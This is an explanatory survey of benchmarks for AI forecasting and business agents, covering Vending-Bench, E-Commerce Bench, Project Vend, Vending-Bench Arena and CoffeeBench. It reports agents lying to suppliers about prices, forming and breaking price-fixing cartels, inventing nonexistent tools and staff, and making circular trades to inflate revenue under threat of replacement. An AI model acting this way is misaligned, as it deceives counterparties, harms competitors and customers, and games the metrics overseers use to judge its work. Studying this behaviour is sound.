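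A model can forecast accurately by relying on other people's judgment. ForecastBench's tournament prompts for market questions include the market price from about ten days before the forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. That made it the best model on market questions at the time, ahead of several newer ones. An agent that searches the web can find current prices even if they aren't in its prompt.

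Dominus calculated how well an agent would do by submitting the price it was shown as its forecast. In August 2026 this would have earned a Brier Index of 70.9 on market questions, better than about three quarters of the 273 entries on the leaderboard. The superforecasters, who also saw prices, scored 75.6, and Cassi's system scored 76.6. ForecastBench's baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the price, hardly better than always forecasting 0.5. With the price they scored 68.1, still below the 70.9 for copying it.

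Dominus also tested 527 sets of forecasts, including many not on the leaderboard, against the market. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Dominus says the comparison is with the price forecasters were shown, but the scoring rule uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, which reflects about ten more days of news. Some of the 442 may therefore have beaten the price forecasters were shown. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market, and would have been significantly better than it if they had been the only two tested.

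An agent whose forecast is close to the market price may have copied the price, or it may have read the same news as the traders and reached the same number. If the test is meant to find an agent that knows something the market doesn't, the forecast fails to show this in either case.

### Foresight Arena

Foresight Arena scores an agent by subtracting its Brier score from that of the Polymarket price at the deadline, so an agent that copies the price scores exactly zero. In the earlier example, the agent scores 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, who designed the benchmark, call this the Alpha Score, although it does not involve removing factor exposure from a portfolio's return.

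Subtracting the market's score from an agent's score shows what the agent adds to the market's forecast. But *Beyond Brier* points out that this doesn't change the agents' ranking when they all answer the same questions, because the same amount is subtracted from each score. An agent that copies the market still ranks above every agent that does worse than the market.

The benchmark is also meant to let outsiders check the results without trusting the organiser. Each round has about seven yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. Before the deadline, the agent combines its forecasts with a secret random number, converts them into a short code called a hash, and posts the hash on a public blockchain. Nobody can work out the forecasts from the hash, so rivals can't copy them. After the deadline, the agent reveals its forecasts and the secret number, and a program on the blockchain checks that they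 produce the same hash, which they wouldn't if even one forecast had been changed.

The program later calculates the scores from outcomes it reads in the system Polymarket uses to pay bettors. This protects the record against editing, but someone still has to choose the questions, and a different choice could produce a different ranking.

Small advantages over the market take a long time to detect. For a market price b, an agent's forecast p and a true probability q, the variance of the Alpha Score on one question is

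4q(1 − q)(b − p)²

In the example, where the agent's forecast is 0.7 and the market's is 0.6, suppose the true probability is 0.7. The agent gains 0.07 when the event happens and loses 0.13 when it doesn't, for an average gain of 0.01. The standard deviation is about 0.09, so the agent would need about 520 such questions for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that an average edge of 0.02 requires about 350 resolved predictions, which would take 50 rounds. For edges between 0.003 and 0.008, they estimate 2,200 to 15,500 predictions, which would take more than 300 rounds.

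The upper figure may be too high, because the estimate assumes that agents typically disagree with the market by 15 percentage points. An agent that disagreed by that much and gained only 0.003 would be wrong in many of its disagreements. If an agent differed from the market by only about 5.5 points and always gave the correct probability, it would have the same edge with much less noise, and about 2,100 predictions would be enough by the same formula. The estimate could also be too low. For example, forecasts on several questions about one election tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less evidence than forecasts on the same number of unrelated questions.

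Foresight Arena's published outcomes are simulated. The paper mentions a live evaluation of five language models in its introduction, but according to its results section, a program generated all the numbers and the model names in the tables are placeholders. The tables are therefore not evidence of how well Claude, GPT or any other model forecasts. They do illustrate the sample-size problem. Three of the simulated agents had small positive scores after 50 rounds, but none of these scores was statistically significant.

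### What a forecast leaves out

A forecasting test measures whether an agent's probabilities are accurate, but not whether it can use them. Suppose a contract costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if an event happens, and an agent correctly believes that the probability is 0.7. It makes ten such bets one after another, wins seven and loses three. Its forecasts, and therefore its Brier score, are the same however much it stakes. But if it stakes a quarter of its money each time, 100 dollars becomes about 124, while if it stakes everything each time, it has nothing left after the first loss.

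Nechepurenko and Shuvalov see the separation of forecasting from trading as an advantage. They cite Prediction Arena, in which six models traded real money on two prediction markets for 57 days and lost an average of 22.6% on Kalshi but 1.1% on Polymarket. Because the same models got such different results, their returns are hard to interpret as a measure of the models' knowledge of the world. But a forecasting score doesn't measure how well an agent chooses the size and timing of its bets, which may be where it fails when managing money.

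As on a fixed benchmark, a terrible answer to one question does not hurt the agent on the next. Events are driven almost entirely by things other than the agent, since the probability it gives normally has no effect on whether a law passes or a company reports a profit.

An agent that makes decisions needs to predict what would happen if it took a given action, and models may be worse at such conditional forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Newer models have probably improved, but conditional forecasts are also harder to score. A shopkeeper choosing between 2 and 3 dollars for a can of drink needs a sales forecast for each price, but the day's sales can test only the forecast for the price charged.

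## Simulated businesses

A tester can run the same day in a simulated shop twice, once with cans at 2 dollars and once at 3, to check a forecast of what would have happened at the price the shop didn't charge. A simulator also runs months of business in hours of computing. But the scores depend on how well its designers invent the customers, suppliers and events.

### How a simulator produces change

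*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) simulates a vending machine business, and later benchmarks have copied or extended it. For each product, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, first makes up three numbers: a reference price, the usual sales at that price, and an elasticity, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. The program stores these numbers and uses them to calculate sales once a day by fixed rules. It adjusts the usual sales for the difference between the agent's price and the reference price, then multiplies the result by factors for the day of the week, the month, the weather and the variety of products on offer. Finally, it adds random noise to produce the sales figure, which is the only part of the calculation the agent sees.

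The suppliers are much less scripted. When the agent emails a wholesaler, the program looks up the real company with a search engine, and GPT-4o writes a reply. A tester can reproduce the weather by using the same seed, but not the email conversations, because the model writes new replies each time.

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) argues that suppliers played by language models behave too randomly and are easy to manipulate. In its simulated online marketplace, fixed bargaining rules set each supplier's price and concessions and determine whether it accepts an offer. A language model only puts the decision into words. Customers also follow a fixed formula, with random variation generated from a seed.

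An agent can make different decisions from one run to the next, so chance can affect its results. Four of the 18 models that Fan and colleagues tested went bankrupt in some runs but not in others. Their conclusion that any difference in results comes from the agent and not from chance is therefore too strong.

Simulators produce several kinds of change. Seasons raise and lower demand in a regular pattern. A supplier going out of business changes the rules more abruptly, since an order that worked last week now brings nothing. E-Commerce Bench also has a calendar of promotions, natural disasters and supply problems that happen regardless of what the agent does. Delivery delays make these changes harder to notice, because the agent pays for stock days before it learns whether anyone wants it.

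### When customers become more sensitive to price

The numbers in this example are an illustration and do not come from any benchmark. A shop buys cans at 1 dollar and sells ten a day at 2 dollars. Demand has a constant elasticity ε, which means that a 1% rise in price always reduces sales by about ε%. Daily sales at price p are then

q = 10 (p/2)^(−ε)

and daily profit is (p − 1)q. For a unit cost c and an elasticity above 1, the price that earns the most is

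p* = cε / (ε − 1)

With an elasticity of 1.5, the best price is 3 dollars. If the elasticity rises to 3, the best price falls to 1.50.

| Price | Sales and profit at elasticity 1.5 | Sales and profit at elasticity 3 |
|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | 15.4 cans, $7.70 | 23.7 cans, $11.85 |
| $2.00 | 10 cans, $10.00 | 10 cans, $10.00 |
| $3.00 | 5.4 cans, $10.89 | 3.0 cans, $5.93 |

An agent that keeps charging 3 dollars after the change earns half of what it could, so its dynamic regret grows by 5.93 dollars a day. If it charges 2 dollars instead, it sells ten cans both before and after the change, and so cannot tell from its sales figures that the customers have changed.

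Even the agent charging 3 dollars can easily misread a fall in its sales. The change in elasticity cuts them from 5.4 to 3.0 cans a day, but so would a 46% drop in the number of people walking past the shop. In that case 3 dollars would still be the best price, because profit would fall by the same proportion at every price. To find out which has happened, the agent has to try another price. At 1.50 dollars it would sell about 24 cans a day if the elasticity had changed, and about 8 if fewer people were walking past.

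In Vending-Bench, the month and the weather multiply a product's sales, while its price elasticity and reference price stay fixed. The agent therefore has to change how much it stocks in summer, but the best price stays the same unless the machine is running out of stock.

### The first Vending-Bench

The agent in Vending-Bench starts with 500 dollars and pays a daily fee of 2 dollars. It can send emails, search the web and check its money and the stock in storage. It fills the machine, sets prices and collects cash by giving instructions to a second agent, which acts as an on-site worker. Each action takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time. A run lasts 2,000 messages, or ends early if the agent cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row.

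In most runs the model sees only the latest 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of its history. It can save older information in a scratchpad and two searchable databases. Backlund and Petersson made each task simple to test whether a model could keep handling such tasks sensibly for a long time.

Agents tended to assume that goods had already arrived on the morning of their expected delivery date. When the worker reported that there was nothing to put in the machine, a person would probably have checked again later. One agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead declared the business closed. When the daily fee continued, it wrote an email to the FBI reporting the charges as a cybercrime. In another run, OpenAI's o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages describing actions without carrying them out.

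A full memory does not obviously explain why sales stopped. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sales stopped an average of 51 days after its memory filled up, and GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one. Across nine models, the correlation between the day memory filled and the day sales stopped was 0.17. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from moderately negative to strongly positive, so the individual cases are better evidence.

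Claude 3.5 Sonnet still had the highest average net worth, 2,218 dollars over five runs, though its worst run ended with 476. The only person to try the task finished with 844 dollars in a single five-hour attempt. This comparison overstates Claude's advantage because net worth included unsold stock at its wholesale price, and in Claude's best run the agent kept ordering new products when it already had goods in storage. Only one of the ten runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini ended with more cash than it started with.

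### Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* simulates a full year and scores the agent more simply than the first version did, by its bank balance at the end. The company, founded by Backlund and Petersson, based several of the changes on its experience with physical vending machines. Some suppliers now overcharge or deliver something other than what they offered, and even honest ones bargain. Deliveries can arrive late, reliable suppliers can go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand refunds. The agent also has better tools for taking notes and setting reminders. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

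The table shows a selection of the published scores, which are averages over five runs. Most come from Andon Labs' leaderboard of September 2026. The scores of GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which used six runs per model instead of five. A Chinese news item from November, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), gives the scores of Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2.

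| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |

Small differences in this table are weak evidence that one model is better than another. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are only 245 dollars apart, but Andon Labs lists margins of ±2,094 dollars for Opus 5 and ±1,181 dollars for Opus 4.7. Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over GPT-6 Astra is also smaller than Astra's margin of ±1,074 dollars.

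Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn roughly 63,000 dollars in the year, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks benchmark results. The best model scored about a quarter of that, though the estimate does not come from a person playing through the year.

Andon Labs found that the best models used their tools at a steady rate all year and obtained their products at good prices. Claude Fable 5.2 ordered in quantities too small for wholesale prices and paid about 40% more for the same goods, according to 新智元. It also had trouble keeping track of earlier information. During the test, it recalled the benchmark's published paper, which may have made it more cautious.

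Some of the good prices came from dishonest bargaining. Claude Opus 5.5 once reduced the prices it had paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda, told a second supplier that it paid $1, and got that price. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up.

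A false quote has no consequences for an agent if the supplier believes it and never checks. Real wholesalers may also believe a false quote, but they can ask for an invoice or stop dealing with the customer. The balance alone doesn't show whether an agent lied. Andon Labs reports that GPT-6 Astra never lied and that GPT-6 Sol did, yet their scores are only about 1,100 dollars apart.

The test is expensive compared with fixed benchmarks. One simulated year with GPT-6 Astra costs about 810 dollars in fees, so five runs cost roughly 4,000 dollars. A year with GPT-6 Sol costs 104 dollars, so the same budget covers almost eight times as many runs.

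### Other businesses, other data

Several groups have since built simulators with more products, more tools or open code. These simulators differ most in where their numbers come from and in what changes during a run.

| Benchmark | Source of market data | What changes | What a tester can repeat | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoGym | Product information from web searches; seasons and elasticities written by language models | Seasonal demand; an online audience that shrinks without attention | Open code, but vending results vary widely between runs | No model leads in all three businesses |
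| E-Commerce Bench | Products and suppliers from Taobao and Tmall, two Chinese shopping sites | Promotions, disasters and supply problems on a calendar | Customers' purchases and suppliers' decisions, but not the suppliers' wording | GPT-5.6 Sol multiplied its money by 14 |
| Business Arena | Listings from Alibaba.com, a wholesale site; search trends and tariff records | Demand, costs, tariffs, legal requirements and rivals' prices | The market conditions at the start and the scheduled events | The best strategy designed by people earned over twice the best model's average |

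The OPPO AI Agent Team's *EcoGym* (2026) shows how much a ranking can depend on the type of business. In a simulated vending business, Gemini 3 Pro finished with an average of $11,272 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with $1,844. Claude did better at running an online platform, averaging 1,595 daily users to Gemini's 1,396. Gemini also did better in a third business, in which the agent works as a freelancer and has to avoid burnout.

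Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that Gemini 3 Pro made just under 5,500 dollars on Vending-Bench 2, about half of its balance in EcoGym's vending simulation. The two simulators have different products, suppliers and tools, so the amounts are useful only for comparing agents within the same simulator.

E-Commerce Bench is a much larger simulation. An agent starts with 100,000 yuan and can run up to four online stores for a year, choosing from 6,886 products and 576 suppliers. About a quarter of the suppliers turn fraudulent. Getting information also takes simulated time. Each working day has 600 minutes, and checking the bank balance uses ten of them.

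GPT-5.6 Sol ended the year with an average of 1.43 million yuan, but it ranked 16th of 18 models at avoiding fraud. Claude Opus 4.7 was best at both bargaining and avoiding fraud, but earned only a middling profit. Fan and colleagues include members of the Alibaba team that makes the Qwen models, and a Qwen model ranked first among those with openly available weights. The code is public, so other researchers can check the result.

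*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) has the agent run a shop that buys from suppliers and sells to businesses abroad. Some of the shocks it faces are modelled on real changes in tariffs between the US and China. Before an event, the agent may see early signs mixed with false rumours, and has to decide which to act on. It also needs permits for each market and pays fines if it trades without them.

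The 15 models Pan and colleagues tested finished with averages from 20,856 to 188,488 dollars, and 51% of all runs lost money. The researchers also wrote fixed programs that followed complete business strategies using only information available to the agents. The best program estimated demand, updated its estimates from its sales and used them to decide on prices, advertising and new stock. It earned more than twice the best model's average. People who knew the arena well designed these programs, so the gap may partly reflect that knowledge, but it still shows that the models could have earned much more.

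CEO-Bench instead covers a company that sells software by subscription. Pan and colleagues count it among the narrower business tests because such a company has no physical goods to buy, ship or store.

Real listings make the products and costs in the newer benchmarks more believable than numbers made up by GPT-4o. They do less to make the simulated customers realistic, because a listing shows the seller's asking price but not how many people would have bought the product at another price. The designers still have to choose a formula for demand.

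### Does a high balance show adaptation?

A high balance on Vending-Bench 2 is good evidence that an agent can stay coherent for a year, because an agent that stops ordering in March, as many did in the first version, cannot reach 15,000 dollars. A high balance is also fairly good evidence of skill at finding and bargaining with suppliers. The benchmark requires some real adaptation too, since the agent has to find a new supplier when one closes.

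A high score on Vending-Bench 2 is weak evidence that an agent would notice a change in its customers. If the benchmark still uses the published sales formula, each product's price elasticity stays the same all year, so an agent could find good prices in the first month, never reconsider them and lose very little.

Even if the designers added a change in elasticity, it might not show up in the final balance. In the example with the cans, an agent that missed the change would lose about $1,070 over 180 days. This is almost equal to GPT-6 Astra's margin of ±$1,074, so a tester who saw only the final balances could not tell the loss from ordinary variation.

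A better test would run the same simulated year twice, with and without the change, and compare the agent's prices after the date of the change. Wang and colleagues made the same kind of comparison in AdaExploreBench. The simulator's designers also know the true elasticity, so they can calculate the best price for every day and measure dynamic regret directly. Fan and colleagues mention a supermarket benchmark, RetailBench, that takes a step in this direction by comparing agents with an oracle that has access to hidden information.

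Some newer benchmarks already examine how agents behave during a run. *AutoVend* (2026), which examines how agents' performance changes over time and with the size of the business, points out that a final result reveals little about why an agent succeeded. In E-Commerce Bench, Fan and colleagues used 8,647 repeat purchases of the same item from the same honest supplier to check whether agents bargained the price down over the year. They found no clear sign of this for 16 of the 18 models. Several of those 16 made a healthy profit, so an agent can evidently earn money for a year without getting better at bargaining, one of its main tasks.

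### What happened in real shops

Anthropic describes running a real shop as a logical step after Vending-Bench. In Project Vend, the company worked with Andon Labs to put an agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop for office staff, and told the agent it could sell more than snacks and drinks. By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. The agents chose the products, prices and suppliers, and people did the physical work.

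These machines had sold goods worth more than 14,000 dollars, but according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), no agent had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in to help. The report attributes this to poor long-term planning and judgment, and to the agents' habit of putting customers' wishes before profit.

The last of these had no equivalent in the first Vending-Bench, where a formula simulated the customers and they could not talk to the agent. In the offices, customers could write to the agent on Slack, a messaging service. One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, offered 50 dollars of store credit for 1 dollar. A customer asked to buy this offer a thousand times, and the agent agreed, then let him pay the 1,000-dollar bill with the credit he was buying. During the same promotion, it accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at 1 dollar. By its own count, it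 had taken 40 dollars for goods that would cost about 493,000 dollars, and it cancelled orders after asking Andon Labs for advice.

Agents also made things up to satisfy people. GPT-5 claimed to have a program that filled Amazon shopping carts and, when asked for details, gave a name and a list of settings for the program, which did not exist. Another model invented a four-person pricing team and named each member. Simulated customers that can only decide whether to buy cannot ask the questions that led to these answers.

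Vending-Bench 2 includes customers who demand refunds, but it scores an agent on its bank balance, so refusing a justified refund can raise the score. Andon Labs found that Grok 4.7 refused most of these refunds. In a real office, the agent would face the same customers the next day, and they might stop buying.

The physical shops also had an unrepresentative set of customers, who worked largely at technology companies. Andon Labs reports that people usually tried to trick each agent several times a day. The company accepted some loss of realism because it wanted to find safety problems. Futurism describes a joint test by Anthropic and the *Wall Street Journal* in which Claude agents running a newsroom shop started with 1,000 dollars, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ran out of money.

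Most of these failures involved models from 2025, while the best balances on Vending-Bench 2 come from models released in 2026. The newer models might run an office shop much better. Having the same models run both the simulated business and a real shop, then comparing the rankings, would show how well the simulator predicts real results.

A more recent project suggests that agents still find real businesses difficult. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents invent their own businesses and compete to make the most profit from real customers. Eight of the businesses on its page, including a printer of funeral programmes and a service called Santa Picked Up, had made a combined 11 sales and lost 1,142 dollars. These agents had to find their customers, whereas simulated vending machines have passers-by from the first day. New businesses often lose money at first, though, and it is hard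 to say how badly the agents did without comparing them with people starting similar businesses on the same budget.

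## Simulated economies of competing agents

In Andon Labs' single-player Vending-Bench 2, suppliers may cheat the agent, but nobody runs a competing vending machine. When other agents run rival businesses, they can respond to everything the tested agent does. This makes the environment more reactive than a demand formula can, but scores become harder to interpret because they also depend on who the rivals were.

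### Rivals as part of the environment

Suppose 40 customers a day each buy a can from the agent's drinks shop or its neighbour, whichever is cheaper. At 3 dollars a can, the agent makes a profit of 80 dollars a day until the neighbour undercuts it. It then earns nothing, although customers still follow the same rule.

Let b be the rival's action and πₜ(b | s) the probability that the rival chooses it in state s on day t. The tested agent then faces the transition rule

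Pₜ(s′ | s, a) = Σ πₜ(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b), summed over the rival's possible actions b.

The P on the right has no time index because the simulator's own rules are fixed, but the rule on the left changes whenever the rival's behaviour does. The environment is stationary if the rival follows a fixed strategy and the state includes everything that strategy depends on, and it becomes non-stationary if the rival learns.

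Even fixed strategies can reverse a ranking. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. A strategy called tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Over five rounds, it compares with constant defection as follows:

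| Strategy | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against tit for tat | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 25 | 9 | 5 |
| Tit for tat | 15 | 15 | 4 |

Against tit for tat, a player who always defects earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other four, for a total of 9. If a share x of the opponents play tit for tat and the rest always cooperate, always defecting earns 25 − 16x on average, while tit for tat earns 15. Tit for tat is better only if more than five-eighths of the opponents play it. Against tit for tat, a player who cooperates four times and defects in the last round does better than either strategy, earning 17.

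The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments of this game around 1980, with longer matches, and described them in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). Tit for tat won both, although it can never outscore its opponent in a single match. A more forgiving strategy, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it, but it finished well below the top in the second, where it met different opponents. The Trading Agent Competition, which began in 2000, was an early tournament of this kind set in a market. Its entrants wrote programs that acted as travel agents and bid against each other for flights, hotel rooms and event tickets.

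### Competing for users

Systems can also affect each other's results without any information that rivals exist. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026) first ranked seven language models on 500 questions from SimpleQA, a fixed benchmark of short factual questions, and then had them compete for ten simulated users.

At each step, five of the users each ask a question. They mostly choose a system according to their current preferences, with some exploration, and update those preferences depending on whether the answer was correct. Six systems compete for the first 100 steps, which use the same 500 questions as the ranking, and a seventh joins for the next 100. The seventh system was Qwen3, the best on the benchmark, in one experiment and DeepSeek V3.2, which had a middling score, in the other.

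Kim and colleagues compare each system's share of the questions with a "fair share", which is its benchmark score divided by the sum of all the scores. The table gives the shares in the second half of each experiment, when all seven systems were present.

| System | Benchmark score | Fair share | Share when Qwen3 entered late | Share when DeepSeek entered late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 60.2 | 28.9% | 36.0% | 57.8% |
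| Kimi K2.5 | 42.5 | 20.4% | 29.4% | 15.8% |
| Llama 3.3 | 27.7 | 13.3% | 5.6% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 27.6 | 13.2% | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.2 | 9.2% | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.8 | 8.1% | 6.6% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS | 14.4 | 6.9% | 6.4% | 4.2% |

Qwen3 won 57.8% of the questions when it was in the market from the start, but only 36.0% when it arrived late. The systems were the same both times, so the order of entry appears to have changed its share by about 22 percentage points. Before the late entries, the market rankings differed from the benchmark ranking only by swaps between adjacent systems. The market shares differed from the benchmark much more than the rankings did. In the second experiment, for example, Qwen3 took 51.6% of the first 500 questions, while its fair share among the six systems was 33.3%.

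Kim and colleagues also suggest that a newcomer to a concentrated market struggles to win the share its ability implies, but the evidence for this is thin. As a newcomer, DeepSeek finished within 1.3 points of its fair share and did slightly better than it had as an established system in the other experiment. Llama had almost the same benchmark score and had been in the market from the start, yet it won only 4.6%.

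The fair share is an odd standard. Nothing in the simulation makes a better system cost more, so users who knew the benchmark scores would send every question to Qwen3. A system may exceed its fair share simply because users have learned that it is the best. Kim and colleagues give no error bars, and a 5% share is only 25 questions, so the order of the smaller systems could easily be due to chance.

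### Vending-Bench Arena

The systems in that market could only answer questions, whereas the agents in Vending-Bench Arena, Andon Labs' multiplayer version of its vending simulation, can email each other, trade goods and send money. Each agent runs a vending machine at the same location as its rivals. According to TechFeed, the agents know that their rivals are AIs, but human pseudonyms hide which model is which. A run lasts about 2,000 turns, according to a slide from a talk by Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson, published by AI Engineer (2026).

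In a February 2026 run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its rivals into a price agreement. Claude World's summary of Andon Labs' post gives the agreed prices as $2.50 and $3.00. Futurism reports that water sold for $3.00 and that Opus 4.6 also directed rivals to expensive suppliers.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than its predecessors, and that the company found no deception or attempts to gain power over others. The model also earned less than its predecessors, both alone and in the Arena.

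Two weeks later Andon Labs reported in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* that some of the old behaviour had returned, and that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion when it competed against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It planned to make a competitor dependent on it for wholesale supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices, and it falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted less. In other business simulations that Andon Labs has run internally, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

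In the July 2026 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 competed against each other. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of one deal. The agents were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

This is a prisoner's dilemma over prices. As a hypothetical example, if the three machines split 90 daily sales equally at $2.15, each would earn $19.50 a day. If Sol then cut its price to $2.14 and every customer switched to it, Sol would earn $57.60 a day and its rivals nothing. The gain would last only until the others responded, and if they matched the price, all three would earn slightly less than under the agreement.

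TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, which relays Andon Labs' post, reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi. These counts do not show which model was least trustworthy, because a model that joins more truces has more to break. Dividing each model's broken truces by the number it joined would be a better measure.

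Opus 5 also invented competitors' quotes when bargaining with suppliers and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs. At one point it recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against it. It later moved towards similar arrangements anyway, including proposals to divide up the products or set minimum prices.

In the round TechFeed describes, Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi with about $3,200. Breaking more truces did not clearly earn a model more money, though one round is too little to tell. Some trade coverage, including Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), gives Opus 5's average in the competition as $11,182, but that is its score in the single-player test. It finished with over a third less in the Arena, probably in part because it had to share customers.

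Balances from Arena runs with different competitors aren't comparable either. Fable 5 played against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, while Opus 5 played against Sol and Kimi. If Fable 5 had finished with more money than Opus 5, it might only have been because its rivals were weaker or more cooperative.

### A coffee supply chain

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) limits this problem by changing only one firm's model between tests. Its simulated economy has two farmers, two roasters and two retailers, each run by a language model that tries to maximise its own net income over 90 days. The model under test runs one roaster, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 runs the other five firms.

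Every firm starts with 7,000 dollars and a little stock. An agent can take up to 20 actions a day, such as posting goods for sale, making an offer or sending a message to another firm. Farmers sell green beans, roasters turn them into roasted coffee, and retailers set the prices that consumers pay. Some changes are outside the agents' control. Weather affects demand, a festival multiplies it by four for two weeks, and a week of bad weather at the farms cuts output to 40% of normal. One farm is cheap but often delivers late or sends less than was ordered, and its customers have to discover this for themselves.

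Sugiura and colleagues ran each of eight models three times and compared them with two fixed programs, one that follows sensible trading rules and one that does nothing.

| Who runs the tested roaster | Its average net income | Rival roaster's average net income |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $15,925 | $2,200 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $14,369 | $3,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $5,577 | −$400 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $5,040 | $400 |
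| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $3,559 | $3,500 |
| Program with trading rules | $3,163 | $10,300 |
| GLM-5.3 | $2,644 | $900 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $2,471 | $200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$210 | −$1,000 |
| Program that does nothing | −$2,806 | $15,700 |

Sonnet 5.5 ran the rival roaster in every row with the same instructions and settings, but its average income ranged from a loss of 1,000 dollars to a profit of 15,700, depending on which program or language model ran one other firm. It made its largest profits against the two programs. Its average income varied much less against language models, and it sometimes lost money against them.

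In the tested role of roaster, Sonnet led GPT-6 Astra by less than the standard deviation of its own runs, 3,541 dollars. Both models were much more clearly ahead of the rest. Sonnet earned its money partly by bargaining hard. Its offers for green beans averaged 15% below the farmers' asking prices, compared with 2 to 9% for the other models, and it paid about 4 dollars a kilo while the others paid 5 to 7.

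Much of that income came at the farmers' expense. The two farms together earned 3,100 dollars in Sonnet's runs and 10,500 in Astra's, while the whole economy earned 44,000 with Sonnet and 54,300 with Astra. Someone choosing an agent to run their own roaster may not mind this, but the result depends on the farmers having only two possible customers. Sugiura and colleagues acknowledge that the same tactics would work less well with more buyers.

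CoffeeBench also tests how much its results depend on the background model. In 30-day runs with five of the models, Qwen3.8-Flash, a weaker model, replaced Sonnet in the other five firms. Astra's average income rose from $3,046 to $7,437, while Kimi's rose only from $740 to $783. The five models stayed in the same order. This is encouraging for the ranking, though more aggressive or more cooperative background firms might still change it. The role a model played affected the order more. Astra was the best retailer, but Opus 5.5 was narrowly the best farmer.

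### Pressure to hit a target

In the main runs, the agents' only goal was to maximise net income, and Sugiura and colleagues saw no misconduct. No tested agent even messaged the rival roaster. The researchers then gave both roasters a revenue target of 20,000 dollars in 30 days, more than any model had reached without a target. They wrote in the prompt that an agent that missed the target would be replaced, that profit was irrelevant, and that how to reach the target was "fully your decision".

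GPT-6 Astra always ran the first roaster. When Sonnet 5.5 ran the second, Astra proposed on the first day that the two firms buy each other's 30 kilos of roasted coffee at $1,000 a kilo, with 90 days to pay. Sonnet had the same target but declined, on the grounds that the swap would "book revenue that has no real economic substance".

In all three runs where Astra also ran the second roaster, the two agents made this kind of exchange, which auditors call a circular trade. Each firm could record 30,000 dollars of revenue while ending up with about as much coffee as before.

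A second experiment replaced the revenue target with a net income target of 8,000 dollars. Circular trades can also inflate profit if the accounts value stock at its purchase price. In one run, each Astra agent sold the other a kilo of green beans for 12,000 dollars. Each firm booked a profit of nearly 12,000 dollars because the beans it sold had cost about 7 dollars and the beans it bought did not count as an expense until it used or sold them. One of the roasters later refused real orders from both retailers because filling them would have used up the expensive beans.

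Sugiura and colleagues repeated the test with a rule that reduces the value of leftover stock to recent market prices at the end of the run. The table shows how many of three runs contained an inflated circular trade.

| Model running the second roaster | Revenue target | Income target, stock kept at purchase price | Income target, stock revalued |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
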